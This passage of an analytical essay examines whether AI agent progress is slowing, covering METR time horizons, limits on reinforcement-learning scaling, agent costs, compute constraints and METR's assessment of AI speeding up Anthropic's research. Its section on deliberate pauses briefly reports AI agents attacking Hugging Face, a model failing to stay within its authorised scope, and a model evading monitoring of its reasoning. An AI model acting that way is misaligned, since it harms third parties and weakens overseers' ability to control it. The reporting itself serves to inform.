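The same four published percentages thus give a doubling time of either five months, which is fairly fast growth, or nineteen months, which is very slow. Doubling every five months is slower than METR's 3.6 months but far from a stall. Doubling every nineteen months would be a stall if that rate lasted for a year.

The doubling time for the 50% horizon is more reliable than the one for the 80% horizon. Because the published percentages are rounded, the 50% doubling time could be anywhere from about four to six months. The 80% horizon is far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, and rounding alone could produce anything from a six-month doubling time to a slight decline. Naam used monthly data for more task lengths, which should give a better estimate of the 80% horizon. His finding also covers a shorter period than the table does, from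 June to October.

Some of the improvement is visible in the raw success rates, without fitting a curve. In October, agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long. The length of task that agents complete at about that rate therefore more than doubled in seven months.

An 80% success threshold mostly measures how often agents fail at short tasks, and some of those failures have little to do with ability. Suppose that a tenth of the tasks labelled as ten minutes long would really take a person a day. An agent that failed all of those could score at most 90% on "ten-minute" tasks, even if it completed every task that really took ten minutes. Such errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length, which lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one. The people METR tested wouldn't have reached 80% on longer tasks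 either. *Where's my ten minute AGI* notes that they succeeded on about half of the one-hour tasks, though many gave up or guessed because of boredom, interruptions or the way METR paid them.

The 80% figure still matters to employers who want to leave an agent unsupervised, because they care a lot about failures on short, routine jobs. If those failures persist while agents get better at long tasks, people will have to keep checking the work, which limits how many jobs disappear. The slow growth Naam found could therefore count against predictions of job losses, even if it is weak evidence of how capable the best models are.

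Evidence from outside the companies gives some reason to expect agents to improve at a similar rate on real work and on benchmarks. Todd's *The most important graph in AI right* reports that agents improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones. But none of those tasks was as messy as original research, so the comparison doesn't cover the research that AI companies do.

The AI Futures Project has also revised its view of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to about 75%. At 75% of the predicted pace, each doubling takes a third longer than predicted. The project conceded far less than Naam wants, and did so before he published his November argument.

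### Have the tasks changed?

Researchers change which tasks they give agents as the agents improve. In March, a researcher might have given an agent a well-defined three-hour task and kept a vague one for herself. By October, she might hand over both. The success rate on three-hour tasks could then stay flat even though the agent had become much better. OpenAI's September post says that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length accounts for the shift to longer tasks, but not for a shift to vaguer or harder tasks of the same length.

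The bias can also run the other way, and Infobae reports that OpenAI warns of this. Part of the rise in success may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, for example because they have learned what agents are good at. There is a hint of this in the September post. Between January and August, agents' work on technical help and on monitoring training runs grew especially fast, and these two kinds of work had the highest success rates in the November breakdown.

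A shift like that can have a large effect. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%). If a fifth of their tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers raise that share to half, the rate rises to 52% without any improvement in the agents. That is a 16-point rise, compared with the 23-point rise OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. Both biases are plausible, and we can't tell from the published averages which is larger.

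OpenAI and Google could settle much of this with data they probably already have. The most direct test would be to save a random sample of tasks from one month, such as June, with the code as it stood then, and give them to each new model without access to the later solutions. Little improvement on those tasks by October would mean that agents' progress had slowed. If success rose much faster on the old tasks than on each month's new ones, researchers had been giving agents harder work.

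An easier option is for companies to publish monthly success rates for each combination of task length and kind of work, along with the number of tasks in each. Outsiders could then recalculate the trend while holding the mix of tasks constant. This wouldn't show whether tasks within a category had become vaguer, but people could rate a sample for vagueness without knowing which month each task came from.

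The level of the horizon needs a different check. If OpenAI had some of its researchers do a random sample of the tasks without agents, it would learn how long the tasks really take and how many nobody can finish. It could also record how many minutes people spend correcting an agent on each task. An agent that needs one short answer during an eight-hour job is far more useful than one that needs a researcher to rescue it, but both count as failures if success requires working without help.

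## What produced the gains, and whether it can continue

The experiments with swapped harnesses suggest that most of the past year's improvement in bug fixing came from the models. Developers can improve a model by training it on more text, training it on tasks with checkable results, letting it run longer on each request, or finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. They did all of this at once in 2025 and 2026 and published little about how much of each they used, so outsiders have to use a few charts and price lists to infer what each contributed.

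### More text

A model's training begins with pre-training, in which it repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and the training program adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power (compute) for pre-training as the one before.

The returns from more compute look poor if we consider only prediction error. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord says the error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so halving it takes 20 doublings of compute, about a millionfold increase. A small drop in error can still make a model much more useful, so we can't infer from the exponent how good the next model will be at programming. But each further reduction takes far more compute than the last, and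 Ord expects high-quality text to run short. He thinks this kind of scaling had largely stalled by late 2024, when companies turned to reinforcement learning.

### Why software suits reinforcement learning

To train a model to fix bugs, a company can take a project as it stood before a known fix, have the model attempt the repair many times, and run the project's tests on each result. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the successful attempts. Because the tests check the results, nobody has to read the code. Programmers have been writing tests for decades, so a large supply of training material already exists. Running the tests usually takes little computing power, and a failed attempt on an isolated copy does no harm.

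According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, because a model can't practise such tasks thousands of times a day. For example, someone who chooses a research direction may wait a year to find out whether it was a good one, and even then won't know how the alternatives would have turned out.

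When a task has no test, companies can train the model on ratings from people or another model, but it then learns to produce whatever gets good ratings, which may not be good work. Coding exercises might also teach general habits, such as checking an assumption before acting on it, that help with tasks requiring judgement. Recent models have gone from clearly bad to borderline at designing AI evaluations, which is weak evidence that some of what they learn from coding transfers, though better pre-training could also explain the improvement.

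Ord adds that companies run a lot of RL only on abilities they care about, so benchmark scores are now a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than they used to be. Programming is one of the abilities they care about, which is a reason to expect progress on bug fixing to last longer than progress in other fields. But programmers also have to judge whether a design will still be easy to change in two years, which no test measures.

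### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

RL is an inefficient way to learn. During pre-training the model gets a correction at every token, while in RL an attempt at a bug fix can run to many thousands of tokens and produce a single result, pass or fail. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. Companies could tolerate this inefficiency because they started with so little RL.

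If RL takes up a share f of a fixed training budget, it can grow at most 1/f-fold, even if the company gives up pre-training. If RL takes up 1% of the budget, for example, it can grow at most a hundredfold. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

Ord's version of the argument keeps pre-training constant and lets the total rise. With pre-training compute set at 1, each tenfold increase in RL has this effect:

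| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase is almost free. Once RL matches pre-training, the next one makes training 5.5 times as expensive.

Growing budgets postpone the limit. If RL starts at a fraction f of the total compute budget and grows r-fold a year while the budget grows b-fold, it fills the budget after log(1/f) / log(r/b) years. As an invented example, suppose RL starts at 1% of the budget and grows tenfold a year while the budget triples. RL would then fill the budget in 3.8 years. If it grew a hundredfold a year instead, it would do so in about 16 months.

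If every tenfold increase in RL adds the same amount of ability, slowing from tenfold to threefold growth a year cuts RL's yearly contribution by 52%. That would be just enough to cause a stall if nothing else were improving the models.

Companies mostly keep secret how close they are to this limit. In October 2025, Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A chart xAI showed at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In February 2026, Ord thought RL compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

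Ord estimates the effect of this growth from charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more RL compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. He estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in total RL compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in the data centre that trained it with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

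Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that this conclusion rests on only a few points, from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was such a small part of the cost. In one study of RL methods that Epoch AI cites, one method's scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as another's, although at a much smaller scale. If leading companies have doubled the slope since o1, a hundredfold increase in RL compute now produces the gain that used to take a 10,000-fold increase.

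The ceiling therefore limits how much compute companies can put into RL, but they can still learn to get more out of each attempt.

### Paying for longer work

RL also teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, which adds to the cost of every run. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tries to separate the two effects by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point.

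He plots the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it uses. If it scores higher than the older model at the same number of tokens, the difference is the gain from better training. The rest of the improvement comes from reasoning for longer, up to about 30 times as long on one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
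|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This comparison covers only one pair of models from early in the period, and none of the benchmarks involves coding. Ord says that comparing successive reasoning models would matter more, but outsiders don't have the data to do it. The split also depends on how we assign credit, because the older model couldn't have used 30 times as many tokens productively without the RL.

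Ord's other evidence, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, is the hourly cost of agents, meaning the cost of an agent's attempt at a task divided by the hours a person would need. From a METR chart, he gets about $13 an hour for GPT-5 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, which is also the best rate for a human software engineer. OpenAI's older o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

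The cost per completed task is higher still. At $120 an hour, GPT-5's attempt at a two-hour task cost about $240, the same as a person's. But GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of that length only about half the time, so each completed task cost about $480, not counting the time someone spent finding out which attempts had failed.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's chart increasingly shows what AI can do regardless of cost, and practical use will fall further behind. He warns that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, and the true prices might be several times lower.

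Additional reasoning may also help less on very long tasks. Ord guesses that the benefit drops somewhat once the reasoning exceeds the context window, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual scaling charts stop before that point, so they wouldn't show such a drop.

### Whether rising costs hold progress back

Ryan Greenblatt replies in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that agents may cost more simply because they are doing bigger jobs. If an agent costs $10 for a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor costs $80 for one that takes eight hours, agents are still as cheap relative to people as before. Companies could repeat that kind of progress indefinitely. If the successor cost $480 instead, much of the improvement would have come from using up the agent's price advantage over people, which can happen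 only once.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with some exceptions, probably including the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they don't show that he is right.

Ord's hourly rate already accounts for bigger tasks, so the two mostly disagree about whether that rate is rising. The evidence is thin. Ord finds a weak correlation between longer horizons and higher hourly costs, but Grok 4 and the much older Claude Sonnet 3.5 both cost about $0.40 an hour at their cheapest. METR could settle much of this disagreement by publishing what each leading model costs per hour at its time horizon.

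Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but argues that they soon get cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and the cost had fallen to about a third despite a higher price per token. Overall, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) also finds rapid price falls, including on software engineering benchmarks.

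If both Ord and Epoch AI are right, affordable agents will keep improving, but more slowly than the best ones. Suppose an hour's work by the best agent triples in cost each year, while the cost of any given ability falls by a factor of five each year. The best agent released t years from now will at first be 3^t times too expensive, and will take another 0.68t years (t × log 3 / log 5) to become affordable. Affordable agents would then improve at 1/1.68, or about 60%, of the pace on METR's chart.

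On this model, affordable progress falls below half the headline rate only if hourly costs at the frontier rise faster than the cost of a fixed ability falls. By Epoch AI's estimate, hourly costs would have to rise more than five- to tenfold a year. Such a rise seems unlikely to last, but Epoch AI has doubts about the price trend. Companies get part of the savings by training small models to imitate large ones, and these small models tend to be more brittle and to do unusually well on benchmarks. Capable agents may also have a minimum size.

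### More ability from the same compute

The falling prices come partly from better hardware and partly from better algorithms, a broad category that includes training small models on the output of large ones, running models with fewer calculations, and designing better tasks for reinforcement learning. More efficient algorithms also let a company train a stronger model without buying more chips.

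METR's review of Anthropic's internal data suggests that methods matter a great deal. Progress on the company's index sped up after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research.

Better algorithms don't remove the need for computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which

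rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If a company doubles its R&D compute and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or 37%. If the compute available for experiments falls by half, progress slows by 27%. A chip shortage would therefore also slow research into reducing the number of chips needed.

METR found no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would seriously impede progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. METR isn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

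### A forecast that RL would run out of room

Soon after METR published its January 2026 table, one forecaster used the ceiling argument to make a prediction that we can now partly check. Horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months. The forecaster expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of compute spending, and sketched a return to the old seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026. The forecaster also acknowledged that AI-assisted research might speed progress up instead.

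We can compare several paths from GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Doubling time after GPT-5 | Expected horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months throughout | 46 hours |
| 3.5 months until the end of 2025, then rising gradually to 7 months by the end of 2026 | 35 hours |
| 3.5 months until the end of 2025, then 7 months | 21 hours |
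| 7 months throughout | 13 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues' update reported a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, give or take a factor of two. That makes an immediate return to the old pace unlikely, and an abrupt slowdown in January fits only at the edge of the range. But 40 hours lies between the predictions for no slowdown and for a gradual one, so it doesn't clearly favor either. METR has also changed its tasks since measuring GPT-5, which complicates the comparison.

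The new doubling time of about 3.6 months doesn't rule out a slowdown, because a trend line that includes models from before a slowdown will keep showing the old pace for a while. Still, by November 2026 METR's chart showed no clear sign of the slowdown that the ceiling argument predicted. The best hint of one is the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal records, but that finding depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate.

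The forecast can't be proven wrong until the end of 2027, and it is also too early to test Ord's timing. He wrote in February that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also warned that METR's horizons might keep rising because of extra inference spending, since METR's tests aren't sensitive to cost. The economics could therefore worsen while the horizons keep rising. But Ord accepts that a new way of using compute could take over when the current ones run out, as RL did after pre-training.

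A slowdown wouldn't reverse the progress already made. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven leave the horizon about 11 times longer than it would otherwise have been. Even if the RL boom turns out to be a one-off gain and doubling returns to every seven months, later milestones would still arrive two years earlier than they would have without it.

### Money, electricity and memory

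Once RL can grow only with the budget, progress depends more on how fast the budget grows. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. It argues that more compute leads to better models, which bring in more revenue. Ord suspects that the causation runs mostly the other way, with revenue determining how much compute the company can afford. He doubts that ten times the compute would have produced ten times the revenue.

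The big technology companies can't keep tripling their spending for long. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring annual spending to about $2.3 trillion. Cheaper and faster chips would make compute grow faster than spending, but much of that compute will go to serving customers rather than training models.

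Electricity sets another limit. Epoch AI's ranking from September 2026 put the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site 100 times as big would need about 95 gigawatts. Companies can spread training over several sites and buy more efficient chips, but they can't repeat a hundredfold increase many times.

Coding agents need especially large amounts of memory. While an agent works, the chips keep data about its whole context in fast memory, so a long job takes up space that could serve many short conversations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* concludes that, if current trends continue, a compute shortage is likely soon, particularly for this kind of work. It predicts that the best models will become more expensive and that ordinary users will move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly.

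There could still be many agents despite a shortage at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Employers may have to wait longer or pay more for the newest agents, but the previous year's will be plentiful.

### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its RL training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. After another incident in September, it said it would pause all other training that involved tools for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

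By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi notes that it scores about the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. He calls its improvement on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model a huge jump, while its progress on biology tests was small. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore seems to have delayed OpenAI's next flagship by a month or two. At 3.6 months per doubling, a two-month delay amounts to a little over half a doubling.

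Pauses alone would cause a stall only if they took up more than half of a year, assuming that progress stops completely during a pause and then resumes at the old rate. Pauses in 2026 came nowhere near that total. But more pauses are likely if models become harder to control, and in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some cases. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first publicly released OpenAI model that the company rates as High, its second-highest risk level, for AI self-improvement.

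A coordinated slowdown could last much longer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Without an agreement, each company has a reason to keep its pauses short.

Outsiders can also miss progress that continues during a pause in releases. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported on them in November.

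## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model in their own research. If better coding agents speed up AI research, and faster research produces better agents, progress could continue even after companies find it harder to buy more computing power. People who expect rapid gains to continue often base that expectation on this feedback loop.

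At the extreme, an AI system would design and develop its successor without human help, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement. The company says it hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. But Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers also ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

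### When the loop can sustain itself

Agents can speed up research a great deal without making progress self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether progress becomes self-sustaining depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

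Suppose, with invented figures, that making agents 10% better raises research output by 8%, and that 10% more research output eventually makes agents 5% better. The elasticities are 0.8 and 0.5, so their product is 0.4. An initial 10% improvement in agents then leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, then 0.64%, and the total levels off at about 17%. If the product were 1.2 instead, the same 10% would lead to another 12%, then 14.4%, with each round larger than the last. Progress sustains itself only if the product is at least 1.

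Two obstacles limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a team that writes code ten times as fast may spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, though they seem to be getting stronger. Their paper came out in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic. Two of the paper's nine authors work at METR.

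A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. If the product is r and stays below 1, and growth in chips and staff alone would improve agents at a rate e, the long-run rate of improvement is

g = e / (1 − r).

Agents improve 1.67 times as fast as they would without the loop when r is 0.4, and twice as fast when r is 0.5. So a company may still be well short of a self-sustaining loop even if AI has doubled its rate of progress.

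### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment of whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. It neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

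METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index became 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the new rate, a year of work produces about as much improvement as 23 months did at the old rate. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could start using them, so its trend line includes progress that was not yet public.

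The interval understates the uncertainty. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The index also consists of tasks whose results can be checked, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. METR warns that the improvement may not extend to messy work, but it also thinks the index has sometimes understated real-world progress. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not started rising much faster even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve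 for decades.

METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. That large role is plausible because Anthropic must have done much of the research for its autumn 2025 models before it had the agents those models made possible.

Agents help mostly by assisting people. One researcher told METR that some experiments never used to happen because coding a single idea could take one or two days. With AI's help, people now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described early signs that it soon might.

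METR tentatively concluded that there will be no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of one, which is weaker than evidence that none exists.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate is also missing, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

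Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show other companies how to go faster.

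METR disclosed some of the pressures on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

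The redactions make METR's conclusion harder to refute as well as harder to prove. Rodriguez relays a point from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that survived the redactions. A flaw in the index would therefore weaken the public case but may not affect the evidence that persuaded METR.

### Twelve times as productive

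In October, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

These figures come from informal emoji polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had earlier criticised a survey at Anthropic for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how long people spent answering it.

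Even an accurate answer would not mean that models were improving 12 times as fast, because a programmer may finish in an hour what used to take 12 and then wait a week for a training run. People may also overestimate the speedup because they remember the tasks on which the model helped most and forget the time they spent reviewing its mistakes.

Still, a large personal speedup is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how large the personal speedup would have to be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see its unredacted version.

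Cotra notes that models improve through both more training compute and better software. If the pace of total progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to supply the whole increase. If software used to supply half of the progress, its contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total, so it must improve three times as fast. If it used to supply two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

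If software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, and only labour speeds up, then labour must increase by the square of the increase in progress, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up easy discoveries faster, so they need ever more help to hold the new pace. She estimates an increase in labour of about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the staff's own estimate.

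The match is only weak support, because the calculation assumes that progress has doubled and that AI caused the doubling. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before and software used to supply half of it, software must be improving 1.8 times as fast. That requires a labour speedup of 3.2 times, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. A poll result of 12 would then be far too high.

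### Code and autonomy as measures of speed

Records of what agents produce need as much interpretation as polls do. In a note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that merging eight times as much code means researchers get more than twice as much done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

A calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of s, with all other work unchanged. If s is one half, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research output. But SlopCodeBench showed that agents sometimes write long-winded code. If half of the new code is unnecessary, the useful increase is fourfold and research output only doubles. With that same fourfold increase and an s of one quarter, research output rises by 41%.

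Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning it completes the work under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

If people had handed 26% of their old work to Claude and this took none of their time, they could do 1/0.74 times as much as before, a gain of 35%. Claude could contribute more than this by helping people with the other 74%, or by running experiments that nobody would have had time for. So the index measures how autonomous research has become, but gives little information about how fast research is progressing. Autonomy is limited at OpenAI as well, where agents working alone still fail at more than half of research tasks that take a person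 two to four hours.

In a post quoted by Zvi, Todd extrapolates from the company's figures that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That extrapolation rests on only a few months of data. The last 25% of the work may also take much longer to automate than the first 25% if it consists of choosing what to investigate.

### Other explanations for the doubling

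Anthropic may have been catching up with other developers, since the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, its doubling is a poor guide to how much AI can speed up research elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gained 8 points a year on the index while its rivals gained 12, and that they all now gain 16. The company has doubled its pace, but its rivals have sped up by only a third.

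Ord suggests another reading, which also lowers the figure to about 1.4. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. METR found that training compute didn't grow faster than before, but this reading could still be right because companies add compute in large steps, and one could have fallen just after October 2025. However, the newer internal models mentioned earlier make a lasting change seem more plausible than an isolated jump.

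The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR rules out faster growth in one input, training compute, but a company can also add researchers, data and chips for experiments. One person at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli's analysis in the last section also gives a large role to the compute used for research and development.

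The model Tadepalli uses shows how much this could matter. Suppose software progress has sped up 2.5 times and labour's exponent is 0.55. If research compute stayed on its old path, labour must have sped up 5.3 times. If research compute is twice what that path would have given, labour must have sped up only 3 times. In the second case, AI would still be helping a great deal, but continued progress would depend more on buying chips.

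The dispute over inputs is about what caused the acceleration, and therefore whether that cause can last. It doesn't challenge the doubling itself. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

Anthropic's published estimates were also lower until recently. Its August risk report said that research had not yet doubled in speed, and the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling. Zvi reports that the card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that a later card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7. Adding the newest internal models brought the figure to METR's 1.9. The lower estimates are within METR's wide range, so they cast more doubt on the exact number than on the acceleration itself.

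The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

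Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning sign when AI is a plausible cause. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% quicker than that average, a 1.9-fold acceleration by METR's measure would be about 1.6-fold by the policy's. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez says that Anthropic reported crossing it in a later filing, based on the current pace and on what the company expects from its next models.

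### What follows for continued gains

If METR is right, AI is now helping to improve itself, and its contribution should grow as agents get better. METR's central figures are that progress is twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI's help, progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before, so r in the formula for a weak loop would be 1 − 1.2/2, or 0.4. With the same 80% share, r would be about 0.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and about 0.5 if it is three times as fast.

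All of these values are below 1, which fits Cunningham and colleagues' judgement that the loop cannot yet sustain itself. But the calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new speed, and METR saw some signs that growth rates had risen again recently. If progress is still speeding up, the true value of r is higher than 0.4 and could exceed 1.

Rodriguez describes a strong loop as one in which two years' worth of progress would take one year, the next two years' worth six months, then three months, then six weeks. However long the series continued, these periods would add up to no more than two years. Nobody has observed anything like this yet. One year of faster growth would be consistent with either the start of such a series or a permanent doubling of the rate of progress, which have very different consequences.

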